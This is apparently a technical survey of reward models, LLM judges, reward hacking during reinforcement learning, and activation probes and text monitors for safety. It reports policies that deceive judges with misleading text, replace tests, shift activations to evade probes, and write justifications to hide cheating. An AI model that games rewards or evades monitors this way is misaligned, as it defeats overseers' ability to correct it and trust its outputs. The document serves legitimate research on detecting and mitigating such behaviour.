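They selected the data in two stages. In the first, people checked pairs with the help of search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the results, then collected more pairs like those it got wrong. They repeated this eight times and gathered about a million pairs. In the second stage, they used the trained reward models and language-model judges to filter or relabel the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

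The selection of pairs mattered more than their number. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unselected pairs brought no improvement, while training on about 290,000 selected pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, filtering by language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people improved it by 2.3. The scalar model needs only one pass per response because people and language models had already put a lot of case-by-case effort into its training labels.

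The best model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. It beat the specialised reasoning reward models, including DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, on every benchmark for which both had scores, though most of them had scores on only some of the seven. General reasoning models did better on JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions with objectively correct answers. The 40-million version also used the rejected pairs, with their preference labels reversed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

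| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, 26 million pairs | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Skywork 8B, 40 million pairs | 79.9 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |

More reasoning helped o3-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, most on reasoning and coding questions, where a judge can work through the problem. It helped much less on knowledge questions, where both scalar models were well ahead of o3-mini.

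The Skywork results also weaken the argument that scalar models inevitably rely on superficial features. One benchmark includes cases where the worse response has the more attractive style. The older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model chose correctly in 42% of these cases, and the new 8-billion-parameter model did so in 86.5%. Both are scalar models, so reasoning can't explain the improvement.

The results are weaker evidence about scalar scoring in general, because the competing models had different training data and often different base models. The base model alone had a large effect. With the same data and loss, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 and the one built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3.

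### Performance outside the training data

Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that reasoning judges usually generalise better to unfamiliar cases. They argue this partly on the grounds that scalar models are fragile. In an experiment they cite, a scalar model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and to 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts. But to show that reasoning helps, researchers would have to test a reasoning judge with the same changes and find a smaller drop.

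The survey also compares scalar and reasoning verifiers in nine settings, using data from *Generative Verifiers* and from Khalifa and colleagues' work on process verifiers. In each setting, a verifier helped a language model find or choose an answer, and was scored by how often the final answer was right. The reasoning verifier did better in all nine, by an average of about 4.7 percentage points in the five settings that resembled its training data and 5.4 points in the four that did not. The small difference between these averages may mean nothing, because the tasks differ and many of the figures were read from published charts.

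On VideoRewardBench, however, a scalar model was more accurate than two reasoning judges built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scalar model, Skywork-VL Reward, scored 60.5%, and the base model scored 54.6%. R1-Reward, a reasoning judge trained to judge images, scored 39.0%, and Flex-Judge, which was trained only on text, scored 34.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the two reasoning judges may often have failed to produce a usable verdict, which would be a different problem from poor judgement. The scalar model and the two judges also had different training data.

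*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges of image-based tasks could apply one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or conciseness, when different criteria favoured different responses. Three of the judges had been trained through reinforcement learning to solve visual problems. All three were better at solving problems than their shared base model, but less likely to recognise that two criteria could favour different responses.

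The benefit of reasoning also depended on the task. On problems with verifiable answers, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini judged every criterion correctly for 53% of response pairs, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, which doesn't have a separate thinking stage. On open-ended tasks, the figures were 33% and 31%. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but the pattern matches the JudgeBench results.

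### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison between a scalar and a reasoning reward model would use the same base model and the same training data. Khalifa and colleagues used the same base model for both types but trained the reasoning verifier on far less labelled data, which makes its success more impressive. In *Generative Verifiers*, the reasoning verifier learned from written checks as well as labels, so it had more information per example.

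In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test by training a scalar model and a reasoning judge from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 43,000 examples. They measured agreement with the true rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The scalar model scored 0.673, while the reasoning judge scored 0.497 before reinforcement learning and 0.588 afterwards.

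The researchers had removed the 40% of examples that were easiest to predict from simple features of the text, such as its length. This should have made the task harder for a model that relies on superficial patterns, but the scalar model still did better.

| Comparison | Same base model | Same training data | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking on or off | Yes | Yes | Thinking, but with no scalar model |
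| *Generative Verifiers* | Yes | No, extra written checks for the reasoning verifier | Reasoning |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Yes | No, far fewer labels for the reasoning verifier | Reasoning |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Scalar |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 and specialised reasoning judges | Mostly no | No | Scalar |
| Judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tested on video | Yes | No | Scalar |

The two comparisons that favour reasoning over a scalar model involve mathematics and other problems with definite answers. Lee and colleagues' data also included mathematics, but the scalar model was ahead there too (0.606 against 0.541). The training method, the amount of data and how a judge expresses its scores may therefore matter as much as the subject.

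### Scalar heads that read reasoning

Lee and colleagues found that part of the problem was how the judge expressed its scores. A scalar head that read the reasoning the judge wrote before its scores produced much better rankings than the written scores did, so the reasoning contained useful information that was missing from the scores.

Their own design, LatentRM, combines the two methods. A generator reads the prompt $x$ and the responses, then writes an evaluation $z$. A second model reads everything, and a linear layer converts its internal vector at the position just before each written score into a reward. Let $y$ be the correct ranking. Training maximises

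$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big],$$

where $\theta$ are the generator's parameters and $\varphi$ those of the scalar model. For two responses, $p_\varphi$ is the Bradley–Terry probability. The scalar model learns to rank correctly from the evaluations, and the generator learns to write evaluations that help it. An evaluation that leads the scalar model to give the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 earns a reward of −0.11, and one that leads to a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69. GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards makes no such distinction between a confident verdict and a lucky one.

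The objective is an evidence lower bound in which the reasoning is the latent variable. An encoder that saw the correct ranking could tighten the bound, but Lee and colleagues rejected using one because it would require a second language model and might learn to justify any label.

On held-out examples of the same kinds as the training data, Kendall's tau was:

| Data | Scalar model | Reasoning judge | LatentRM |
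|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.662 |
| Mathematics | 0.606 | 0.541 | 0.685 |
| Science and code | 0.600 | 0.470 | 0.712 |
| Safety | 0.929 | 0.758 | 0.850 |
| Adversarial pairs | 0.807 | 0.702 | 0.887 |
| All examples | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.712 |

Reasoning gave the scalar head a clear advantage on science, code and mathematics, but the plain scalar model was best on safety. The joint objective added little, since a version that trained the generator and the scalar head with separate objectives reached 0.706 overall. LatentRM has to generate its evaluation before it can score anything, so it takes as much computation as a reasoning judge.

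Earlier reward models that write a critique before giving a scalar score learned from a stronger model's critiques or from a filtered selection of their own. Writing a critique first doesn't always help. On VideoRewardBench, one such model was 51.2% accurate, compared with 55.2% for its base model used as an ordinary judge. Adding up the critique-writing model's scores from seven runs improved its accuracy by two points, while majority voting did not help.

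### Heads that output a distribution

Another design keeps the single forward pass but predicts a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a test of this design on multiplications of large random numbers, which were unlikely to have appeared in the training data. The scores varied much more than on familiar cases. An operator could use this variation to identify cases that need a slower check.

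These heads have not clearly made the scores more accurate. The Skywork team compared scalar models derived from Gemma 2 27B and found that the plain version had the best average across the benchmarks, ahead of variants with modified losses, including a variant that predicts quantiles of the score.

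## Training a policy against a fast or a reasoning judge

A benchmark tests a judge on responses collected beforehand. In training, the judge's scores change the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. Whenever the judge overrates some kind of response, the policy learns to write more of it, so training itself makes the judge's errors more common.

Suppose 1% of the policy's responses are of a kind that the judge overrates. On a fixed test, this can lower the judge's accuracy by about one percentage point. If training doubles the odds of such a response every 50 steps, these responses make up 91% of the policy's output after 500 steps. In the experiments so far, letting the judge reason has delayed or changed the policy's exploitation of the judge's errors but has not removed it.

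*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score $J$ for a response $y$ as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Averaging several verdicts reduces only $\varepsilon$. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ while real quality stays the same or falls.

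### Which errors a policy exploits first

A policy can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes writes the flawed response and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share that contain the flaw, and $f$ is the probability that the judge accepts them. With 256 responses per step, a flaw in 1% of responses that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A flaw in 3% of responses with 30% acceptance earns 2.3, so the policy should exploit it first, although the judge accepts it less often.

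In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. Acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first flaw exploited in six of these runs, and frequency alone in two. Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy beforehand to make the flaws more common. In three comparison runs without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

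A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Policies never exploited a judge on easy problems. GRPO rewards a response relative to others for the same prompt, so a flawed response that the judge accepts earns a higher relative reward when most of the honest attempts fail.

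### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the standard way to measure this problem. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard". They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used these to train and validate smaller scalar reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' responses.

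The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the first formula is for choosing the best-scoring of $n$ responses and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the first curve peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from more than that makes the result worse. The researchers fitted the first formula to data with up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

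Random noise in the scores can explain part of the shortfall. If the noise has the same variance as real quality, the gold score should rise half as fast as the smaller model's score, but it should never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

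Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did no more than stopping training early would. The researchers also warned that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the formulas might fail for policies that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treated the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as two separate limits on what optimisation can achieve.

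In mathematics, researchers can use correct answers instead of a gold model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on grade-school problems, using judges that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning or seeing the correct answer. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four percentage points.

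With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. More accurate judges were generally fooled less, but even the 7-billion-parameter judge eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy made no clear gain with that reward either.

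### Policies trained on reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of fast and reasoning judges. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. This judge used a 0-to-9 scale to score about 164,000 responses to a wide range of instructions. The researchers used these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

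The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

for predicting $\hat s$ when the gold score was $s$, and −1 for an invalid answer. This second stage mainly taught them to give their answers in the right format.

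On a fixed test of 738 responses, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor penalties for moving away from the original policy prevented it.

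The gold scores of policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read outputs from one of these policies and found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge. Its responses failed to do what users had asked and included text that misled the judge about their quality. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used the same strategy.

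The gold judge's instructions already required very low scores for manipulative responses. Several rewritten versions, some aimed at this strategy, also failed to stop it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on a set of difficult prompts. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses also learned to deceive, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts. The other two policies trained with the pointwise judge, both Qwen models, scored lower than the Llama policy on the benchmark.

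### Distilled reasoning, rubrics and reasoning effort

To find out why policies trained against the reasoning judges got such high gold scores, Liu and colleagues varied how the judges were trained. The table shows the judges' agreement with the gold judge on the fixed test and the gold scores of the policies trained against them.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
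| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Intermediate |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

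The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point on the fixed test, but only the one trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores. Reasoning alone was therefore not enough. With rubrics that the gold judge wrote for each prompt, the non-reasoning judge reached the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it still failed under the gold judge.

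Longer reasoning by the judge led to higher gold scores. But the judges with less reasoning also agreed less with the gold judge, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning length from the effect of verdict quality.

One explanation for all these results is that judges learn the gold judge's weaknesses when they copy its reasoning. Exploiting these shared weaknesses raises a policy's gold score, while exploiting a non-reasoning judge's errors lowers it because the gold judge doesn't share them. On this view, the high gold scores reflect how similar the judges were and are weak evidence of the responses' quality.

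### A comparison that favours fast judges

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in creative writing. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to match a gold judge with 32 billion. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but policies trained against the judges that answered immediately scored higher with the gold judge in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference between the policies' peaks was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of direct comparisons.

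Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In a separate test, a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version of the judge, which had 82.3% accuracy.

The gold judge in this study was a Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning. The fast judges had the same format and kind of training, while the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning without copying any of the gold judge's reasoning. The two studies therefore agree in that the judges most like the gold judge produced the highest gold scores.

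Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences may explain part of the fast judges' advantage. When a different language model compared the best outputs from two of the settings, it chose those from policies trained with fast judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking. High gold scores also coincided with formulaic writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a fast judge began with the same line.

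### Rewards built from rankings

A reasoning judge can also lose its advantage when the training program converts its verdict into a number. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model and a reasoning one on the same 40,500 preference examples, though the reasoning model also learned from the human-written explanations. The reasoning model was clearly better at ranking pairs of responses on two benchmarks, but most of this advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning.

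The judge usually compares each new response with a reference response, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the new response being better. When the judge reasons before giving a verdict, that probability is often close to 0 or 1. If three of four responses beat the reference, all three then get almost the same reward, even if one is much better than the others.

Wang and colleagues instead count how many comparisons each response wins. In one version, each response is compared with the others for the same prompt. If four responses win three, two, one and no comparisons, GRPO gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With the collapsed probabilities, the advantages would be 0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last.

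A second version compares each response with a few fixed "anchor" responses, which takes fewer judgements when there are many responses. In both versions, the judge can vote several times on each pair. The table shows results, in per cent, for a policy and reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 (chat) | ArenaHardV2 (chat) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
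| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Reasoning model, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Reasoning model, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| The same with eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

The mathematics result is the most informative because the problems have known answers, whereas the chat benchmarks depend on language-model judges, which policies can deceive. Counting wins uses more of the judge's ranking ability, but it doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting the judge. The pairwise judge in Liu and colleagues' study also rewarded responses for their share of wins within a group, and the policy still learned to deceive it.

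### Monitors as a penalty during training

Developers can also keep the original reward and add a monitor that penalises cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained a Qwen3-4B policy on programming problems where it could earn full reward by replacing the tests that checked its code. The paper compared two monitors, an activation probe and a Qwen3 235B judge that at first gave verdicts without reasoning. With either monitor, most of the ten training runs still ended in reward hacking.

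Policies trained against the probe first exploited its existing errors. Once reward hacking was common, their internal activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, even though the policies received only the penalty and no direct information about how the probe worked. Policies trained against the judge more often added explanations that made the cheating look legitimate. Explanations appeared after the code in 29% of cheating responses with the judge, compared with 5% without a monitor.

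Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels, so the errors had no pattern for a policy to learn. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

A monitor with 90% accuracy can be enough to discourage cheating if its errors are random. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points and lost 3 if the monitor caught it, so its average value was $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$. An honest attempt was worth about 1.25. At these values, cheating becomes worthwhile once the monitor catches less than 75% of cases, which can happen when the policy learns to avoid detection.

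Four language-model judges had similar accuracy on a fixed test before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate. With reasoning, GLM 5.1 seemed more easily persuaded by comments that justified the cheating.

Replacing the judge may not solve the problem, because evasion can carry over to judges that the policy has never encountered. In three runs, training against Qwen3 235B reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges on the same outputs fell by 30% to 34%. Combining judges may not solve it either. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a jury preserves doubts that several judges share, and those doubts can turn into refusals in the trained model.

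The results also depend on how developers use the monitor. Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, while strong ones shifted more of the policy's learning towards avoiding the monitor. With the strongest graded penalties, 40% of runs against the probe ended with the policy giving only incorrect answers. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations, but policies could still exploit the probe's existing errors. Dropping flagged responses brought no benefit with judges.

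Easier problems also reduced reward hacking, because honest attempts earned more reward. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to a task in which the policy wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. A more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier prompts, reduced the rate of reward hacking by 86 percentage points, while an improved probe reduced it by only nine. The probe detected 68% of invented facts in its training dataset, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged as the policy learned.

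## Activation probes, fixed classifiers and monitors that reason

A deployed model no longer trains against its monitor. The monitor must instead handle user inputs unlike its training data and any changes the company makes to its rules about what to allow.

The company can choose between an activation probe, a text classifier trained on fixed categories of harm, and a monitor that reads the current policy and may reason in writing before it decides.

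### From token scores to a verdict

The averaging probe described earlier gives each token a score $s_t = w^\top x_t$ from its activation vector $x_t$, then takes the mean. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared this with five other ways to combine, or pool, the scores. For a text of $L$ tokens, leaving out the constant term, the six are:

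| Pooling | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Last token | $s_L$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=i}^{i+W-1} s_t$, for windows of $W$ tokens |
| Softmax | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with weights $a_t$ proportional to $e^{s_t/\phi}$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with weights $a_t$ proportional to $e^{q^\top x_t}$ |

In both softmax and attention pooling, the token weights add up to 1. Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with high scores, while attention pooling learns a second vector $q$ that determines the weights.

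Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token request score 5, all the others score −1, and a positive overall score raises an alarm. Mean pooling gives −0.94 and misses the request, while the highest rolling mean over ten tokens is 5, which catches it. An attention probe that gives each of the ten tokens 55 times the weight of any other token also catches it, with a score of about 1.1. In a million-token request, however, the same ten tokens get only 0.05% of the total weight, and the probe's score falls almost to −1.

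Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but every additional harmless passage adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless text will trigger at least one about 1% of the time if it has 1,000 tokens, and almost always if it has 900,000.

### The cost of each monitor

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) gives approximate formulas for the number of arithmetic operations that each monitor adds. Here $H$ is the length of an activation vector, $L$ the number of tokens and $P$ the number of parameters in a text monitor. The last column uses $H = 4{,}096$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $P = 8$ billion.

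| Monitor | Operations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | $2H$ | 8,192 |
| Mean probe | $LH + 2H$ | 4.1 million |
| Rolling-mean probe | $2LH + 2L$ | 8.2 million |
| Attention probe | $4LH + 5L$ | 16.4 million |
| Text monitor | $2PL$ | 16 trillion |

The text monitor needs about four million times as many operations as the mean probe. By the same formula, writing 500 tokens of reasoning would add roughly 8 trillion operations. The probe formulas leave out the forward pass that produces the activations, so an operator who has to run a second large model just to get them loses this advantage.

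### Probes and text monitors with the same training data

Guan and colleagues trained four probes on activations from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. On the same 20,000 labelled responses, they trained a 7-billion-parameter text monitor that gave its verdict in a single pass. They also tested Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a published safety classifier, without further training. The test set contained 829 of Qwen2.5-32B's own responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

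The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a harmful response scores higher than a safe one. It was 0.982 for the best probe, which used mean pooling, and 0.995 and 0.996 for the text monitors. The difference mattered more when they set alarm thresholds intended to give 5% false alarms. The mean probe then detected 98.6% of harmful responses but flagged 19% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard detected 96.8% and flagged 5.6%. The researchers set the thresholds using only 51 safe responses, which may be why the probe missed its target by so much.

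The results were closer when the monitors checked responses as the model wrote them. The rolling-mean probe detected 91% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard detected 95% and raised false alarms on 5.8%. Qwen3Guard typically raised its first alarm 3% of the way through a response, and the probe typically did so at 14%. The 7-billion-parameter monitor detected only 57.5% of harmful responses, although it scored very well on complete responses.

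The probes did much worse on another model's writing. Guan and colleagues ran responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through the 32-billion-parameter model to get activations. The mean probe's AUROC was 0.784 and the rolling-mean probe's was 0.887. The text monitors scored higher, at 0.955 and 0.916, even though they did not see the smaller model's hidden reasoning, which the probes' input included.

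### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and rated their stakes. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words like "trivial", then trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical records, conversations involving tools, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes.

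The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, which used about a million times as much computation. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model detected 55%. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 were, about 4% of the probe's alarms and 5% of the language model's would be correct. Neither would be accurate enough to block users without a further check.

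Results also varied between datasets. On one of the two datasets that the researchers held out entirely during development, the probes beat every language model except Llama-3.3-70B. On the other, a collection of posts about mental health, the probes did worse than almost all the language models, and the researchers could not explain why.

Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not fine-tune any language models on these examples, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of monitor benefits more from them.

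Individual words and unrelated requests could also mislead the attention probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people got a lower score when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary.

### Long inputs and other shifts

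Long inputs had a much larger effect in Kramár and colleagues' tests of probes that detect cyberattack requests. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by placing short requests before, after or between the contents of software repositories.

Their solution was a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest one:

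$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j},$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $a_j$ its attention weight. Text outside a window has no effect on that window's average, so a long prompt can't dilute a short harmful request. The table compares this rolling attention probe with other monitors. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
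|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| Maximum probe with 20 scores per token | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 7.6 | 38.5 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.0 |
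| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.2 |

The mean probe missed nearly all the long attacks, and the maximum probe detected all of them but flagged most harmless long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling attention probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, so the better pooling method prevented most of the errors caused by this shift to longer prompts.

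It did not do the same for other shifts. The rolling attention probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks and new jailbreaks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fewer known jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the new jailbreaks by rewriting attack requests as stories.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. According to the paper's text, one probe beats all the language models, but in its results table Flash and Pro are ahead of every probe. The differences are small and the error bars are wide, while the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

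The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score. The best designs it found also took maximum scores over tokens. One had a weighted error of 2.5%, not significantly different from that of the best hand-designed probes.

### Probes with adjustable computation

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a probe that does more computation on ambiguous prompts. If $z$ is the average activation vector for a prompt, the score with terms up to degree $n$ is

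$$P_n(z) = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}^\top z)^k.$$

The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe, and the higher terms capture combinations of activations. Training fits the degrees one at a time, freezing each before fitting the next, so the probe's output is usable after any degree.

After each degree, the probe converts its running score into a probability $p$ and stops if $p \le \tau$ or $p \ge 1-\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, it stops after the linear terms if $p = 0.97$, but goes on to the quadratic terms if $p = 0.6$. The probe is still amortised, like an attention probe, although the amount of computation varies between prompts.

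The researchers tested the probe on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Using all five degrees raised F1 by 0.04 to 1.35 points over a linear probe, depending on the language model. Stopping early often gave about the same result as using all five degrees, with little more computation than a linear probe.

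The absolute saving is tiny, though. For Gemma 3 27B, evaluating all five degrees takes about 1.4 million multiplications, while averaging the activations of a 1,000-token prompt takes 5.4 million additions.

### Many readable probes at once

A company with many separate policies may want to run many probes together. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) replaces the usual weighted sum with a short logical rule over SAE features, such as "feature 1 or feature 2, and not feature 3". Each input to the rule records whether a feature fires at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. Being able to read the whole rule helped the researchers discover that some probes relied on accidental patterns in a dataset.

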